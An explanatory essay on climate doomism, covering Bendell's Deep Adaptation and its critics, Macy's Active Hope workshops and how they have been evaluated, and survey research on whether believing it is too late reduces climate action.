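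Extinction Rebellion recruited people with a message of despair. *Against deep adaptation (for geo-communism) in critiquing Jem Bendell* (PESA Agora, 2020) gives its motto as "Hope dies, Action begins". Bendell helped to open the movement's International Rebellion in April 2019. He told the crowd that they were rebelling without "a vision of a fairy-tale future where we have fixed the climate", because it was right to slow the change and reduce the harm. The movement demands emission cuts from governments, so it plainly thinks that cuts would do some good. Presumably it had only given up hope that someone else would deal with the problem.

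### The scientific rebuttal

In July 2020 three activists with scientific training criticized Bendell's paper from inside the movement. In *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation*, Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt (2020) reject the claim that collapse is inevitable. They accept that some form of collapse is plausible if governments do not make enormous efforts, and they support mass disruption to make governments act.

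Nicholas and colleagues first dispute Bendell's claims about Arctic sea ice. Ice reflects sunlight and open water absorbs it, so melting causes further warming. Bendell had relied on the oceanographer Peter Wadhams, who expected an ice-free summer within a few years and thought it would probably increase the warming from human CO2 by half, or about 0.4 °C. Nicholas and colleagues put the effect of ice-free summers at 0.15–0.2 °C, about half of which had already happened, and say that 0.4 °C would require the Arctic to be free of ice all year. Wadhams had also predicted ice-free summers by 2018, which did not happen.

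Bendell had also raised the possibility of a sudden release of methane from the seabed, but the evidence for this is poor. He took some of his methane readings from Arctic News, a blog that had once forecast 20 °C of global warming by 2040 by fitting an arbitrary curve to Arctic temperatures. Nicholas and colleagues write that permafrost and seabed deposits emit some 2–10 million tonnes of methane a year, compared with about 100 million tonnes from fossil fuels.

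They also accuse him of confusing "non-linear" with "unstoppable". Children's growth is non-linear, for example, but it eventually stops, so projecting a baby's growth rate over eighty years would greatly overestimate the person's height. Climate models already include many non-linear processes.

The most damaging objection is that Bendell neither defined collapse nor explained how climate damage would cause it. Even if he was right about the ice and the methane, he still needed an argument that a hotter planet would make states, trade and food supplies fail within a few decades.

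Nicholas and colleagues are less fair when they attribute to Bendell a scenario in which methane leads to collapse, collapse to nuclear meltdowns, and meltdowns to extinction. He was describing what McPherson and others believed, and said he could find no evidence to support or refute the part about nuclear power stations. He rightly objected to the attribution in a line-by-line reply.

Nicholas and colleagues also argue that believing collapse is inevitable damages the movement, because it gives deniers something to use against it and makes protest senseless. There is no reason to pressure a government that is about to fall. One of the protesters who disrupted the London Underground at Canning Town, against the wishes of most of the movement, reportedly cited McPherson's predictions. Bendell answers that many people who expect collapse do take part in civil disobedience, and writes of the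 power of having nothing to lose. Nicholas and colleagues partly concede this. They say Bendell's paper is a relief to some readers because it resolves the strain of seeing how little everyone else is doing.

### What Bendell changed and what survives

Bendell published a revised edition thirteen days after the critique appeared. The main changes were these:

| Subject | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
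| Collapse | "An inevitable near term social collapse", with no definition | "What I believe to be" an inevitable collapse, with a definition and a statement that the paper does not prove it |
| Arctic ice | An ice-free summer would add half as much warming again as human CO2 | Only an Arctic free of ice all year would do so, and some scientists expect a smaller effect |
| Methane | Recent readings taken from Arctic News | Published studies of recent readings |
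| Non-linear change | No clear distinction from unstoppable change | Not necessarily unstoppable, though reasonable to treat as such in large natural systems |

The change in the first row matters most. In the 2018 abstract, Bendell presented inevitable collapse as a finding. In 2020 he called it his personal conclusion, based on an overview of social, economic and political factors that he had not yet published. Readers therefore can't check his argument that collapse is certain, and the revised paper gives them no reason to share his certainty.

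Bendell also said that Deep Adaptation had never required anyone to believe collapse is inevitable, since some of its followers think it is only likely. But the revised paper still gives "the inevitability of societal collapse" as the agenda's starting point. Other claims are careless. The revised paper reports that two climate scientists calculated a 20% chance of human extinction this century, but Bendell's reply to the critics gives their figure as 1 in 20.

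In December 2020 he replied on his institute's blog to the climate scientist Kate Marvel, whose criticism had appeared in The New York Times. He denied that he had confused the loss of reflective ice with a tipping point (IFLAS, 2020).

Several of Bendell's claims do not depend on the disputed science. One is that people need to prepare for serious harm. His critics agree, partly because the sea will keep rising even if emissions fall fast. The four questions are useful even to a coastal town that thinks severe disruption is possible but not certain. Bendell also argues that environmental charities have little incentive to admit failure to their donors. He once worked for WWF, which wanted all of Britain's wood imports to come from sustainable forests by 1995. It then changed the goal to "well-managed" forests by 2000 and, he says, quietly forgot the targets. Nicholas and colleagues find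 the point about incentives compelling, though they know of no conclusive evidence for it.

His advice to individuals is different. He suggests that academics may have to quit their jobs or even their careers, and whether that is wise depends on how likely collapse is and how soon it would come. *Deep Adaptation and its critics* (2020), a blog post by a scholar of religion, treats Deep Adaptation as a spiritual movement whose purpose gets lost when people attack or defend it on empirical grounds. This view is fair for people who come to the movement to grieve with others, as they might through Joanna Macy's exercises, but it does not help those who, according to Nicholas and colleagues, changed their life plans largely because of the Deep Adaptation paper's predictions.

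### "Hopium" and "brightsiding"

Gottlieb, a critic of Mann's side, argues in *Hope vs Hopium* that the accusation of doomism mainly serves to neutralise people who doubt that the climate crisis can be solved under capitalism. He says people who blame the economic system get called doomers, while those who speak of market trends and small victories get a hearing. He also thinks scientists and reporters who soften bad news to protect the public are being paternalistic, and that this makes climate policy an easier target for the far right. He sees little evidence that doomism is a serious political obstacle.

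Mann applied the label "soft doomism" to James Hansen, a scientist who is asking for more action, which supports part of this. But Gottlieb infers the purpose of the accusation from who benefits, much as Mann does with doomism and the oil industry. Nicholas and colleagues are a clear counterexample, because they attack doomism out of a desire for a radical movement. They write that ending the fossil-fuel industry's dominance could require the largest expropriation of private wealth in history.

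In *The biggest mistakes in climate communications, part 2*, Bendell calls the opposite error "brightsiding", a term he takes from the Australian climate writer David Spratt. It means presenting the climate positively however bad the news is. He thinks it comes from companies that hope to sell solutions, professionals whose careers depend on success stories and a culture that fears despair. He points to a video, "We WILL fix climate change", with more than 8 million views, and to machines that take CO2 from the air. According to one comparison he cites, a working plant needs two years to capture what the singer Taylor Swift emits in one.

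Bendell's main example is a survey by the communications firm Futerra and the polling company Ipsos, which asked 20,000 people in 27 countries about climate change. Only 17% thought humanity could reduce it and would succeed. Futerra called those who thought humanity could not reduce it "fatalists", and those who thought it could but would not "defeatists". A fifth of people under 35 said it was too late to fix climate change, a share 66% higher than among older people. Futerra called their fatalism deeply worrying. He accuses the firm of treating young people and the poor as emotionally deficient when they are being realistic.

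Bendell has a point about the "defeatists", whose political forecast may well be correct. But people who think that nothing humanity does can reduce climate change are wrong, and "fatalist" is the right word for them. Bendell would call them pessimists, which hides their error.

He also dismisses the claim that warming could stop after net zero, saying that it depends on impossible scenarios and leaves out methane. Hausfather's estimate does include methane. The scenarios are unrealistic, since nobody will end emissions overnight, but modellers use them to separate the warming that past emissions have caused from the warming that future emissions would add.

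### Studying the worst cases

Nobody needs to think collapse certain, or even likely, to want researchers to study it. Luke Kemp and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, argued that scientists had neglected the possibility that climate change could lead to worldwide societal collapse or human extinction. They proposed research on four questions:

1. Could climate change cause mass extinctions?
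2. How could it kill or sicken people in enormous numbers?
3. How vulnerable are societies to crises that set off further crises, such as wars or financial crashes?
4. How can researchers combine this evidence, and evidence about other global dangers, in a single assessment?

They also addressed the worry that such work would spread despair. They noted that research in the 1980s on nuclear winter (the cold and famine that could follow a nuclear war) had increased public concern and helped the campaign for disarmament.

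Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr and Justin Ritchie replied with *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022). They thought researchers had already focused too much on extreme scenarios, because many studies assumed emissions far higher than now looked plausible. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic risks were neglected, plausible and safe to study.

Both sides can be partly right. The highest emissions scenarios may be implausible, but moderate emissions could still cause extreme warming if the climate is more sensitive than the best estimate, or if thawing land releases more carbon than expected. Studies of extreme heat are also little help in predicting how well governments and food markets would cope with 3 °C of warming. If collapse is possible but unlikely, there is reason to spend more on preventing it, whereas if it were certain, the money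 would be better spent on something else.

### Activists who think the catastrophe has begun

In *Toward a postapocalyptic environmentalism?* (2018), the Swedish sociologists Carl Cassegård and Håkan Thörn gave the name "postapocalyptic" to environmental activism that starts from loss. Its activists believe that the catastrophe has already happened, is under way or can't be prevented, whereas the older kind of activism warns of a future disaster in order to avert it.

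In *Postapocalyptic narratives in climate activism* (2022), Joost de Moor looked for this outlook among climate activists in five European cities. He found that many held it but that it had little effect on their strategy. They kept campaigning for emission cuts and tended to leave the belief out of their public message for fear of discouraging people. Bendell similarly describes an 18-year-old who kept campaigning despite doubting that turning up and acting early would be enough to solve the crisis.

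So people can believe that catastrophe is unavoidable and remain active for years. But fieldwork among activists can't show how common this is, because those who lost hope and quit are no longer at the meetings where researchers find people to interview.

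## Active Hope and other ways of acting without expecting success

Many of the activists de Moor studied had stopped expecting to prevent catastrophe but kept campaigning. Joanna Macy, an American scholar of Buddhism and systems theory who died in 2025, spent more than forty years developing exercises to help people do this. She believed people can act without expecting a good outcome.

### From nuclear despair to Active Hope

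Macy's method grew out of her own despair. In the Mind & Life Podcast's *Systems Change* (2026), Stephanie Kaza, a retired professor who had worked with her, recalls that Macy once took her two children to a Jacques Cousteau symposium. Exhibit after exhibit filled her with pain, and she was in despair for about a year. Later, while leading a session for academics, she set aside the script and asked people what they really felt about the world. She called the resulting method despair work and described it in a pamphlet. Activists in Europe, frightened by the new American missiles there, photocopied it and passed on thousands of copies.

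In the late 1970s, Macy, the psychologist Chellis Glendinning and the activist Fran Peavey were worried about nuclear war. According to the Work That Reconnects Network's *From Despair to Empowerment*, they noticed that people who shared their fear and anguish in groups became more ready to act. Macy published a handbook for group leaders, *Despair and Personal Power in the Nuclear Age*, in 1983. She thought that people who seem apathetic are often holding back feelings they fear would overwhelm them, and that this uses up energy they need for action.

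Nobody in those groups knew how likely a nuclear war was, and it might still be prevented entirely. Macy later used the same exercises for rainforest destruction and climate change, where much of the harm had already happened. From 1998 she called them the Work That Reconnects. Chris Johnstone, a British resilience trainer with a background in mental health, wanted to reach people who would never attend a workshop, so he interviewed her in 2008. Their conversations became *Active Hope* (2012), which they revised in 2022.

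### The definition and its three steps

Macy and Johnstone start from two meanings of the word "hope". In one, to hope for something is to think it reasonably likely. A person who needs this kind of hope before she acts will do nothing about the problems where she rates the chances low, and these may be the most serious ones. In the other, hope is a desire, and she can say what she wants to happen without saying how likely it is. Active Hope builds on desire. Macy and Johnstone describe it as something people do, like tai chi, and they give it three steps:

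1. Take a clear view of reality.
2. Identify what you hope for, as a direction in which you would like things to move or a value you would like to see expressed.
3. Take a step in that direction.

None of the steps depends on the odds of final success, which is why Macy and Johnstone say the practice needs no optimism and works even where people feel hopeless. People act on what they intend to bring about rather than on what they expect to happen. Friends of the Earth Ireland's *Workshop Opportunity*, an invitation to one of these workshops, quotes Macy's summary: "Active Hope is not wishful thinking."

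The two editions differ in their forecast. Johnstone says on the Mind & Life Podcast that in 2012 he and Macy wrote that people might prevent a catastrophic collapse if they acted in time, but ten years later the two thought it was already unfolding. Readers had also told him that the "Great Turning", the book's name for a shift to a society that sustains life, sounded like a fairy tale. So he and Macy rewrote it as a process and asked what it would look like if it were happening through the reader now. Their outlook had darkened and the practice survived, as their theory says it should. But a practice that people can continue through any amount of bad news cannot by itself show them when to change their plans.

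Other writers use "active hope" differently. The review article *From eco-anxiety to eco-hope* (2024) uses it to mean facing both the gravity of the crisis and the promise of a sustainable future through prompt collective action, so this kind of hope does depend on thinking success possible. *Hope in the Anthropocene* (Chalmers, 2023), a master's thesis about a climate course at McGill University, takes the idea from other scholars, including the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire. Evidence about active hope in these senses doesn't apply to Macy's workshops.

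The three steps might work like this for a woman who campaigns for her city to reach net zero by 2035 and puts the chance at 5%. First, she takes a clear view and accepts that the council is short of money and that the city will almost certainly miss the date. Second, she asks herself what she hopes for and finds she cares less about the date than about people heating their homes with less gas. Third, she decides to press the council to insulate one block of 200 flats, and she thinks she has a one in three chance of persuading it. If she succeeds, the block will burn less gas every winter, whether or not the city reaches net zero by 2035.

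She has replaced a target, which the city will either hit or miss, with a direction in which any progress counts. That suits climate change, where partial success still helps. But she still had to predict that insulation would save gas and that the council might agree. Active Hope lets her act without good odds of reaching the final goal, but she still needs to compare the steps she could take. Otherwise she may pick the one that feels most meaningful instead of the one that does the most good.

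It also doesn't fully answer a fatalist, who can take the third step only as a way of expressing a value, like a man who refuses to cross a picket line at a factory that is closing anyway. All-or-nothing goals, such as preventing a nuclear war, are also harder cases, because the worth of each step depends on how much it changes the probability of success or on the value it expresses.

### The four stages of a workshop

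Johnstone has asked many people why they turn away from the world's problems. Some say that looking is too painful, others that they could do nothing anyway, and others that events beyond their neighbourhood have nothing to do with them. The Work That Reconnects is meant to counter all three reasons in four stages, which Macy called a spiral. A workshop can last two hours or a weekend and begins with an agreement to keep what people say confidential.

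The first stage is gratitude. In a common exercise, people work in pairs. One partner completes open sentences, such as ones about what she loves about being alive or a place that mattered to her as a child. The other listens without interrupting or giving advice, and then they swap. Shayontoni Ghosh, who leads workshops in India, says on the podcast that this grounds people and gives them more capacity for the next stage.

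For "honouring our pain for the world", many groups use the Truth Mandala. They sit around a circle divided into quarters, which hold a stone for fear, dead leaves for sorrow, a stick for anger, and an empty bowl for emptiness or need. Anyone who wishes steps in, picks up an object and speaks of that feeling. The others acknowledge what they hear without arguing or consoling. At the end the leader names another side to each feeling: it takes courage to speak of fear, people grieve for what they love, anger can come from a passion for justice, and an empty bowl has room for something new.

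The aim is to change what people think their distress means. Those who saw it as a weakness may come to see it as a sign that they care. In *Gaian psychology in practice*, Johnstone compares it to grief after a death in the family, which people don't treat as a fault in the mourner. He also describes a quieter version in which partners complete sentences such as "When I consider the condition of our world, I think things are getting…".

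Newcomers may find "Seeing with new eyes" the strangest stage. Its best-known exercise is the Council of All Beings, which Macy and the Australian activist John Seed developed for rainforest campaigners in 1985. Each person chooses another being, such as an animal, a river or a mountain, and makes a simple mask. The group meets in a circle, and each member speaks as their chosen being about what people are doing to it. A few at a time take off their masks and sit in the middle as humans, listening in silence. The beings then offer the humans some quality of their own, such as a mountain's patience. The exercise is meant to counter detachment by giving participants a wider sense of whom they belong to and act for.

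In "going forth", people return to pairs and make plans. One partner asks a set list of questions and writes down the other's answers. What would you do for the world if you knew you couldn't fail? Which part of that could you do in the next year? What do you already have that would help? How might you stop yourself? What will you do this week? Because the first question assumes success, a person can find out what she wants before she considers the odds. By the end she has told someone else about a small, definite thing she intends to do.

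Ghosh credits the method's effect to this strict order, in which people plan only after they have spoken about their pain. That is plausible, since someone trying not to think about a danger is unlikely to plan well for it. But no study described below compared different orders, and Kaza says researchers still need to find out whether the exercises, the leader or the time spent matters most.

### Solnit, Marvel and groups for grief

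The American essayist Rebecca Solnit also wants people to act without a promise of success, but she argues for this by disputing the gloomy forecast. She wrote *Hope in the Dark* (2004) after worldwide protests had failed to stop the invasion of Iraq. In her view, nobody knows what will happen, and this uncertainty leaves room to act. Optimists and pessimists both excuse themselves from acting because they think they do know.

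One of her examples is a member of Women Strike for Peace, an American campaign against nuclear weapons, who felt foolish protesting in the rain outside the Kennedy White House. Years later the protester heard the famous paediatrician Benjamin Spock, by then a prominent campaigner, say that seeing a few women protest there in the rain had been his turning point.

The story shows that protest can work in ways the protesters never see, but not how often this happens, because people rarely tell stories about pickets that changed no one's mind. Solnit's argument is a good answer to Bendell's certainty that society will collapse, though uncertainty also includes the chance that things will turn out worse than expected. The argument is less help to someone who is uncertain but has good reason to put the chance of success at 2%, and no help to someone mourning a loss that has already happened.

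Kate Marvel, the climate scientist who criticised Bendell in The New York Times, recommends courage instead of hope. In her essay *We Need Courage, Not Hope, to Face Climate Change* (2018), she writes that people often ask her for hope and that she can't offer much, since the climate has already changed and will go on changing. She defines courage as "the resolve to do well without the assurance of a happy ending", and she accepts grief too. Like Macy, she tells people to act without expecting to win. They differ partly over the word "hope", which Macy uses for what a person wants and Marvel uses for an expectation she doesn't have. Macy also provides exercises for people who can't become courageous just by deciding to.

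Climate cafés give people a place to talk but, unlike Macy, don't ask them to make a plan. They follow the model of death cafés, informal meetings where strangers talk about dying. *What happens in Climate Cafés?* (Calabria and Marks, 2024) describes the version run by the Climate Psychology Alliance, a group of therapists and others based in Britain. Two facilitators invite people to choose an image or a natural object and say what it brings up. Everyone then talks about their thoughts and feelings for the rest of the two hours, and nobody asks them to do anything afterwards.

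The Good Grief Network, which LaUra Schmidt and Aimee Lewis Reau founded in the United States in 2016, falls between a café and a workshop. Its members meet in small groups for ten sessions, each on one step of a programme modelled on groups for relatives of people with addictions. They begin by accepting how severe the situation is, later grieve for harm they have caused, and finish by putting their energy back into efforts they find meaningful. Like Macy's spiral, the programme ends with action, but its members meet with the same people for weeks.

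### What the evaluations found

In the early 1990s Johnstone began to doubt whether his workshops did any good. A year after each residential workshop he ran between December 1992 and November 1993, he sent a questionnaire to everyone who had attended, and 31 of 40 people replied. More than 90% said the workshop had strengthened their feeling that they could make a difference, and over half gave this one of the two highest ratings. More than 80% said it had changed their lives, and about a quarter of the total said it had done so "very deeply".

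He also asked about harm. Six people reported some, and one rated the workshop "very deeply" harmful. They mentioned personal grief that the workshop stirred up and, in one case, feeling rejected by the group. All six rated the workshop at least as healing as harmful. The person who reported the most harm had left early, and later went into therapy and was able to move on.

Johnstone calls the study small and says he did it more out of curiosity than for academic rigour. He was asking his own participants about his own work, and the nine who didn't reply may have been less pleased with it. He asked whether people felt able to make a difference, but didn't measure what they did.

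His later evidence covers more people but has the same weakness. *Active Hope* has become a free seven-week course of videos and exercises, and over 12,000 people have taken part. He says on the podcast that over 90% of those who finished it and answered a survey reported a significant gain in motivation and in the belief that they could make a difference. But only a little over 400 people answered, about 3% of participants, and the results exclude anyone who dropped out because the course did nothing for them.

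Hamilton (2022) writes in *Alchemizing Sorrow Into Deep Determination* that most published research on the workshops comes from people who also lead them. Hamilton, a geographer at the University of Reading, interviewed 17 people in 2017 and 2018. Thirteen had done the Work That Reconnects or joined an Active Hope group, and four had taken the Carbon Literacy Project, a one-day workplace course on carbon footprints. She wrote to them again about a year later and held seven follow-up interviews.

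Nic, who had been an activist before a series of festival workshops, wept in an exercise where people stepped up to bowls of water and spoke of their grief. Nic left with what the paper's title calls "deep determination" to continue. Evie, a member of an Active Hope book group, found the problems less scary once she faced them. She became a vegetarian, probably as a direct result, and grew more reluctant to fly. But she was still tempted to put the subject "back in its little drawer".

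The interviews give a believable account of how the workshops might help people continue, by making painful feelings easier to bear and showing people that others share those feelings, but they can't show how often this happens. All 17 people were white, nearly all had been to university, and most of those from Macy's workshops already practised mindfulness or something similar. Workshop leaders had passed on the invitation to them. Hamilton also found that people without a campaign group or any follow-up had trouble acting on their resolutions. Sally joined Extinction Rebellion because she was angry that her employer had not followed up its training, but she had attended the carbon footprint course and none of Macy's workshops.

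A qualitative study from the University of Galway, also titled *Active Hope* (2024), asked people who had attended workshops how they felt about climate change, how they coped, and whether Active Hope had affected either. The conference abstract gives no number of participants and no findings. Anu Pictures, which sells workshops, writes on its page *Ecological Storytelling & Wellbeing* that Galway research found Active Hope fosters new perspectives, helps people cope together and increases hope and motivation to act. A seller's summary is a weak source, and even if it is accurate, a study of people's own impressions can't separate the effect of the exercises from that of a pleasant day with like-minded people.

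Eaton (2022) conducted online interviews with 11 people connected to the Work That Reconnects for *Embodied Environmental Justice*, her master's thesis at the University of California, Davis. Some described the practice as life-saving, and Eaton concludes that it can restore people's balance with themselves and the Earth. Interviewees also had serious complaints, which bear on the objections below. The sample leaves out people who tried the practice once and never returned, and those still connected to it have probably benefited from it.

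There is even less evidence on climate cafés. Calabria and Marks interviewed seven British women after a café and again three months later. The women felt less alone and less contemptuous of people who ignored climate change. They said they felt "topped up" and "fortified", but couldn't name a specific change in behaviour that the café had caused. Most were already active, and most had attended only once. The Open University has been preparing to assess cafés with its students and to recommend a design for a larger study in 2027.

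The evidence for related programmes is little better. Marks, Atkins and colleagues (2023), in *Stories of hope created together*, piloted a three-hour school workshop intended to create a realistic, active hope. Six pupils agreed to take part and four completed it. *A Scoping Review of Interventions for the Treatment of Eco-Anxiety* (2021) found only two studies that had evaluated an intervention. One followed a group who discussed their dreams. The other surveyed past members of Carbon Conversations, small groups that met six times to talk about cutting their emissions and how they felt about it. Both reported that members became more willing or able to act, and some Carbon Conversations members made quite radical cuts to their emissions. These two studies are the closest there is to evidence about behaviour, but neither looked at Macy's groups.

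### What nobody has tested

None of these studies measured people before and after one of Macy's workshops, or compared participants with similar people who had not attended. *‘The Work That Reconnects’* (Jones and Johnstone, 2024), a paper for cognitive behavioural therapists, says the method has received "minimal scientific research attention", even though Johnstone has an obvious interest in the method's success. In 2025, *Maintaining Resilience and Well-Being in the Era of Climate Change*, the plan for a trial with rural children, also described the evaluation of eco-anxiety treatments as minimal.

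So nobody knows whether people who attend do more for the climate afterwards, or stay in a campaign longer, than they otherwise would have. Organisers often offer the workshops to help people stay. *Embracing Healing Justice* (Marian, Thebe and Siddiqui, 2024) describes two held for Irish campaigners, which were meant to restore their energy and help them avoid burnout. It would take months or years to find out whether they did. Surveys that link action hope to climate engagement can't settle the question either, because they don't test any workshop.

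A fair test would be simple to design. Researchers could recruit workshop applicants for a study and randomly assign half to attend at once and half a year later. They would then count hours of volunteering, donations and, most importantly, how many people were still campaigning after a year. If 50% would still be active without the workshop and 60% with it, the study would need nearly 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A weekend retreat is far too small for that, but a course with 12,000 participants could recruit enough people.

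Researchers also haven't tested the claim that sets Active Hope apart, that it works without optimism. To test it, they would have to ask people before a workshop how likely they thought success was, then see whether those who said 5% gained as much motivation as those who said 50%. The workshops may mostly help people who are privately fairly hopeful and temporarily discouraged. They may also work by making people more optimistic, in which case they would still be useful, but Macy's explanation would be wrong.

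### Spiritual, self-selecting, or therapy in place of politics?

The exercises draw on Buddhism and on deep ecology, a philosophy centred on all life on Earth rather than on human beings. Speaking as a river will put some people off, and Ghosh concedes that outsiders may take the work for "white nonsense". The theory can put people off too. Johnstone writes that the planet acts and feels through people as a family does through its members. A person's grief about a forest fire is no evidence that the planet is grieving, though it is good evidence that the person cares about forests.

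The best reply is that most of the exercises don't need the theory. Two people can take turns listening to each other, and make a plan, without any view about the planet. Jones and Johnstone stress the parallels with cognitive behavioural therapy. Phoebe Tickell, a former scientist whom Macy trained, adapted the method for councils and companies, where the emphasis on grief and despair had not had the effect she wanted. She turned the Council of All Beings into an "interspecies council", a meeting that considers a decision from the point of view of other species. Policymakers in Britain have used it, and residents of the Norwegian town of Oppdal have been using it to help decide how to build there. Such adaptations make the work easier for outsiders to accept, but evidence about a half-day council meeting wouldn't show whether the original workshops work, and evidence about the workshops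 wouldn't show whether the meeting does.

Some of Eaton's interviewees objected that the exercises borrow from Indigenous traditions without acknowledgement, that people treat Macy as a guru, and that commitment to social justice was superficial. Eaton notes that many members are white women. The network now publicly admits cultural bias in its practices. A group of facilitators formed in 2017 has been revising the exercises and training others, but Eaton found that the problem remained in 2022.

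The workshops attract people who are already committed. Hamilton says they are mainly for people with some existing interest in social and environmental problems, and her review of earlier studies found that the benefits were most common among those who were already active. Climate cafés attract a similar crowd, and 74% of the 88 people at ten recent ones were women. Facilitators can fairly answer that they are trying to keep campaigners going. But success at that wouldn't show that the workshops can recruit people who have given up, let alone people who have never cared.

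The most serious objection is that talking about feelings can replace politics. If a campaigner feels better after a workshop but never contacts the council that approved the new road, the workshop has eased her distress but done nothing about its cause. This objection applies more to cafés than to Macy's workshops, because cafés leave out action on purpose. Calabria and Marks consider a related danger, that cafés could become the only place where people express such feelings, which would let everyone else go on ignoring those feelings. They saw no sign of this among the seven women, most of whom said they found it easier to talk about climate change afterwards.

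Facilitators reply that the work isn't meant to comfort people. Kaza says it is about "liberating and motivating" them. Kathleen Rude, a leader in the network, told The College Fix, a conservative American news site about universities, that people at first see such emotions as something wrong that they need to get rid of. The method's history and design support these replies, because it came out of the campaign against nuclear weapons and ends with a plan for action. Extinction Rebellion, a protest movement, has used it too. In some countries, open dissent is also dangerous. Ghosh describes facilitators who advertise in very bland terms because a workshop that criticised the local government would bring the police.

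Good intentions aren't evidence of good effects, though, and there are hints on both sides. Some of the women in the café study liked having two hours in which nobody told them what to do, and one returned to work with new ideas for action. But Nic, who got so much from the grief exercise, told Hamilton that activism itself was the best thing they had found for avoiding depression. If that is true of many campaigners, joining a friendly, well-run campaign might help them as much as a workshop, and would also put pressure on the council.

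## Does believing it is too late stop people from acting?

Michael Mann warns that doomism may lead people into inaction, which is a psychological claim that researchers can test. Few people hold the full belief that it is too late. People who think humans can't affect the climate are less willing to act, while those who only doubt that others will do enough are more willing. No experiment has yet shown that coming to believe it is too late makes a person do less.

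### How many people think it is too late

Surveys of American adults give figures from 9% to about 60%, depending on the question. The answers below come from the polling company YouGov, the Pew Research Center, and two editions of *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2025 and its autumn successor, 2026), a regular survey by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University. Kennedy and Pula (2026) report the Pew survey in *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*.

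| Survey | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, December 2025 | It is already too late to avoid the worst effects | 9% |
| Yale and George Mason, May 2025 | It is already too late to do anything | 16% |
| YouGov, December 2025 | Climate change is likely to cause human extinction | About 25% |
| Yale and George Mason, November 2025 | I feel hopeless about global warming | 40% |
| Yale and George Mason, May 2025 | One person's actions won't make any difference | 44% |
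| Kennedy and Pula (Pew), March 2026 | Countries will not do enough to avoid the worst effects | About 60% |

When YouGov asked people to choose between several views, the most popular, with 40%, was that the world could still avoid the worst effects of climate change, but only with drastic changes. About a quarter of the same people thought human extinction likely, so roughly three-fifths or more of that group did not say it was too late. Many of them presumably expect extinction if governments carry on as they are, which is a warning rather than fatalism.

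Some of these answers make little sense as forecasts. In YouGov's *Climate Change* poll of May 2025, 28% thought human extinction likely, but 33% thought it likely that the Earth would become uninhabitable for all life. The second outcome would kill everyone on Earth. Some people probably use such questions to show how worried they are.

The Yale and George Mason statement is stronger than YouGov's, because someone can think it too late to avoid the worst effects and still think it worth limiting them. Yet more people agreed with it, 16% against the 11% who chose "too late" in YouGov's poll the same month. One likely reason is that people tend to agree with a statement when they aren't offered an alternative. Only 3% agreed strongly. Some of the others who agreed may think that warming is natural and that people never had any power over it.

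Pew asked people to predict whether countries would do enough about climate change. The share of Democrats (including people who lean towards the party) who expect countries to fall short rose from 51% in 2022 to 69% in 2026. Over that period the Trump administration left international climate agreements and weakened limits on power plants. But 92% of Democrats also want the United States to take part in international efforts on climate change, so at least 61% expect countries to fall short and still want the United States to take part.

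People can feel hopeless without having a view on whether action works. Hopelessness rose by six points between May and November 2025, when 37% said they felt hopeful. Worry barely changed, from 64% in November to 66% in April 2026, according to the spring 2026 edition of *Climate Change in the American Mind*.

In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues asked 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate change, and more than half agreed that humanity is doomed. Those who agreed may have been expressing fear, predicting that governments will fail, or saying that nothing can help. Only the last of these is doomism, though commentators often cite the result as evidence of doomism among the young. In YouGov's May 2025 poll, 9% of Americans under 30 said it was too late to avoid the worst effects of climate change, compared with 10% of those aged 65 and over.

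Mann thinks doomism may threaten climate action more than denial does. In the United States the two beliefs are about equally common: 16% agreed in May 2025 that it was too late to do anything, and 16% said in April 2026 that global warming was not happening. Convinced deniers outnumber convinced doomists, though, with 10% extremely or very sure that it was not happening. The polling better supports Mann's claim that doomism sidelines likely campaigners. In YouGov's May poll, 15% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 said it was too late, compared with 6% of Trump voters.

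### Do fatalists do less?

The broadest evidence that this belief stops people from acting comes from a 2019 analysis of two international surveys that together covered more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People who saw climate change as dangerous were more likely to have changed their behaviour and to be willing to pay to address it. Both were less likely among people who thought it unstoppable. The link between seeing danger and acting also depended on whether people thought climate change unstoppable, which suggests that fatalism may hold back even people who are concerned.

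The researchers used a simple, general measure of behaviour. They avoided specific acts such as installing solar panels because in some countries the panels are too expensive or not on sale. A general measure makes countries easier to compare, but it provides little evidence about campaigning, the kind of action Mann cares about most.

Another study from 2019 separated two kinds of pessimism, constructive doubt and fatalistic doubt. The researchers collected people's reasons for hope and doubt about climate change and turned them into survey questions. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) gives an example of each kind of doubt. A constructive doubt is that most people are unwilling to take individual action, and a fatalistic one is that humans can't affect the climate because "you can't fight Mother Nature". The researchers also asked how likely people were to contact officials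 or sign petitions, and whether they supported policies such as regulating carbon emissions.

People with more constructive hope or constructive doubt were more willing to act and more supportive of climate policy. People with more fatalistic doubt or false hope were less willing and less supportive. Constructive hope and constructive doubt also seemed to work together. Someone who thinks people will reduce climate change but are not yet doing enough has a reason to push them.

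This result is good evidence against treating all pessimists as one group. The Democrats who told Pew that countries will not do enough hold something close to constructive doubt, and nothing here suggests that it makes them passive. The result is weaker evidence about doomism, because the fatalistic doubts are about God or nature being in control. Someone who says you can't fight Mother Nature may well believe that humans didn't cause the warming, which would explain her low support for carbon rules, but Jem Bendell's readers think humans caused the problem and have left it too late.

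The Vancouver researchers' 2024 measure deals with this better because it includes only people who think the crisis is urgent, which rules out most deniers. But it doesn't distinguish constructive doubt from fatalism.

All these surveys measure what people report. Brittany Bloodhart, a social psychologist and co-author of the study of hope and doubt, told Undark that it measured how willing people said they were to act, and not what they did. Even with perfect records of behaviour, a correlation between fatalism and inaction would have at least three possible explanations:

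- Fatalism causes inaction, as Mann thinks.
- Inaction causes fatalism. A man who doesn't want to give up his flights may find it comforting to decide that flying less would make no difference.
- Something else causes both, such as distrust of government, poverty or political loyalty.

Distrust of government could make people both more fatalistic and less likely to take climate action, even if fatalism itself had no effect on action. Imagine 1,000 people, half of whom trust their government. Among those who trust it, 10% are fatalists and 40% take climate action. Among those who don't, 40% are fatalists and 20% take action. Suppose that within each half, fatalists act as often as everyone else. Overall, 60 of the 250 fatalists act (24%), compared with 240 of the 750 others (32%). A survey would show that fatalists do less, but changing their minds would not lead more of them to act.

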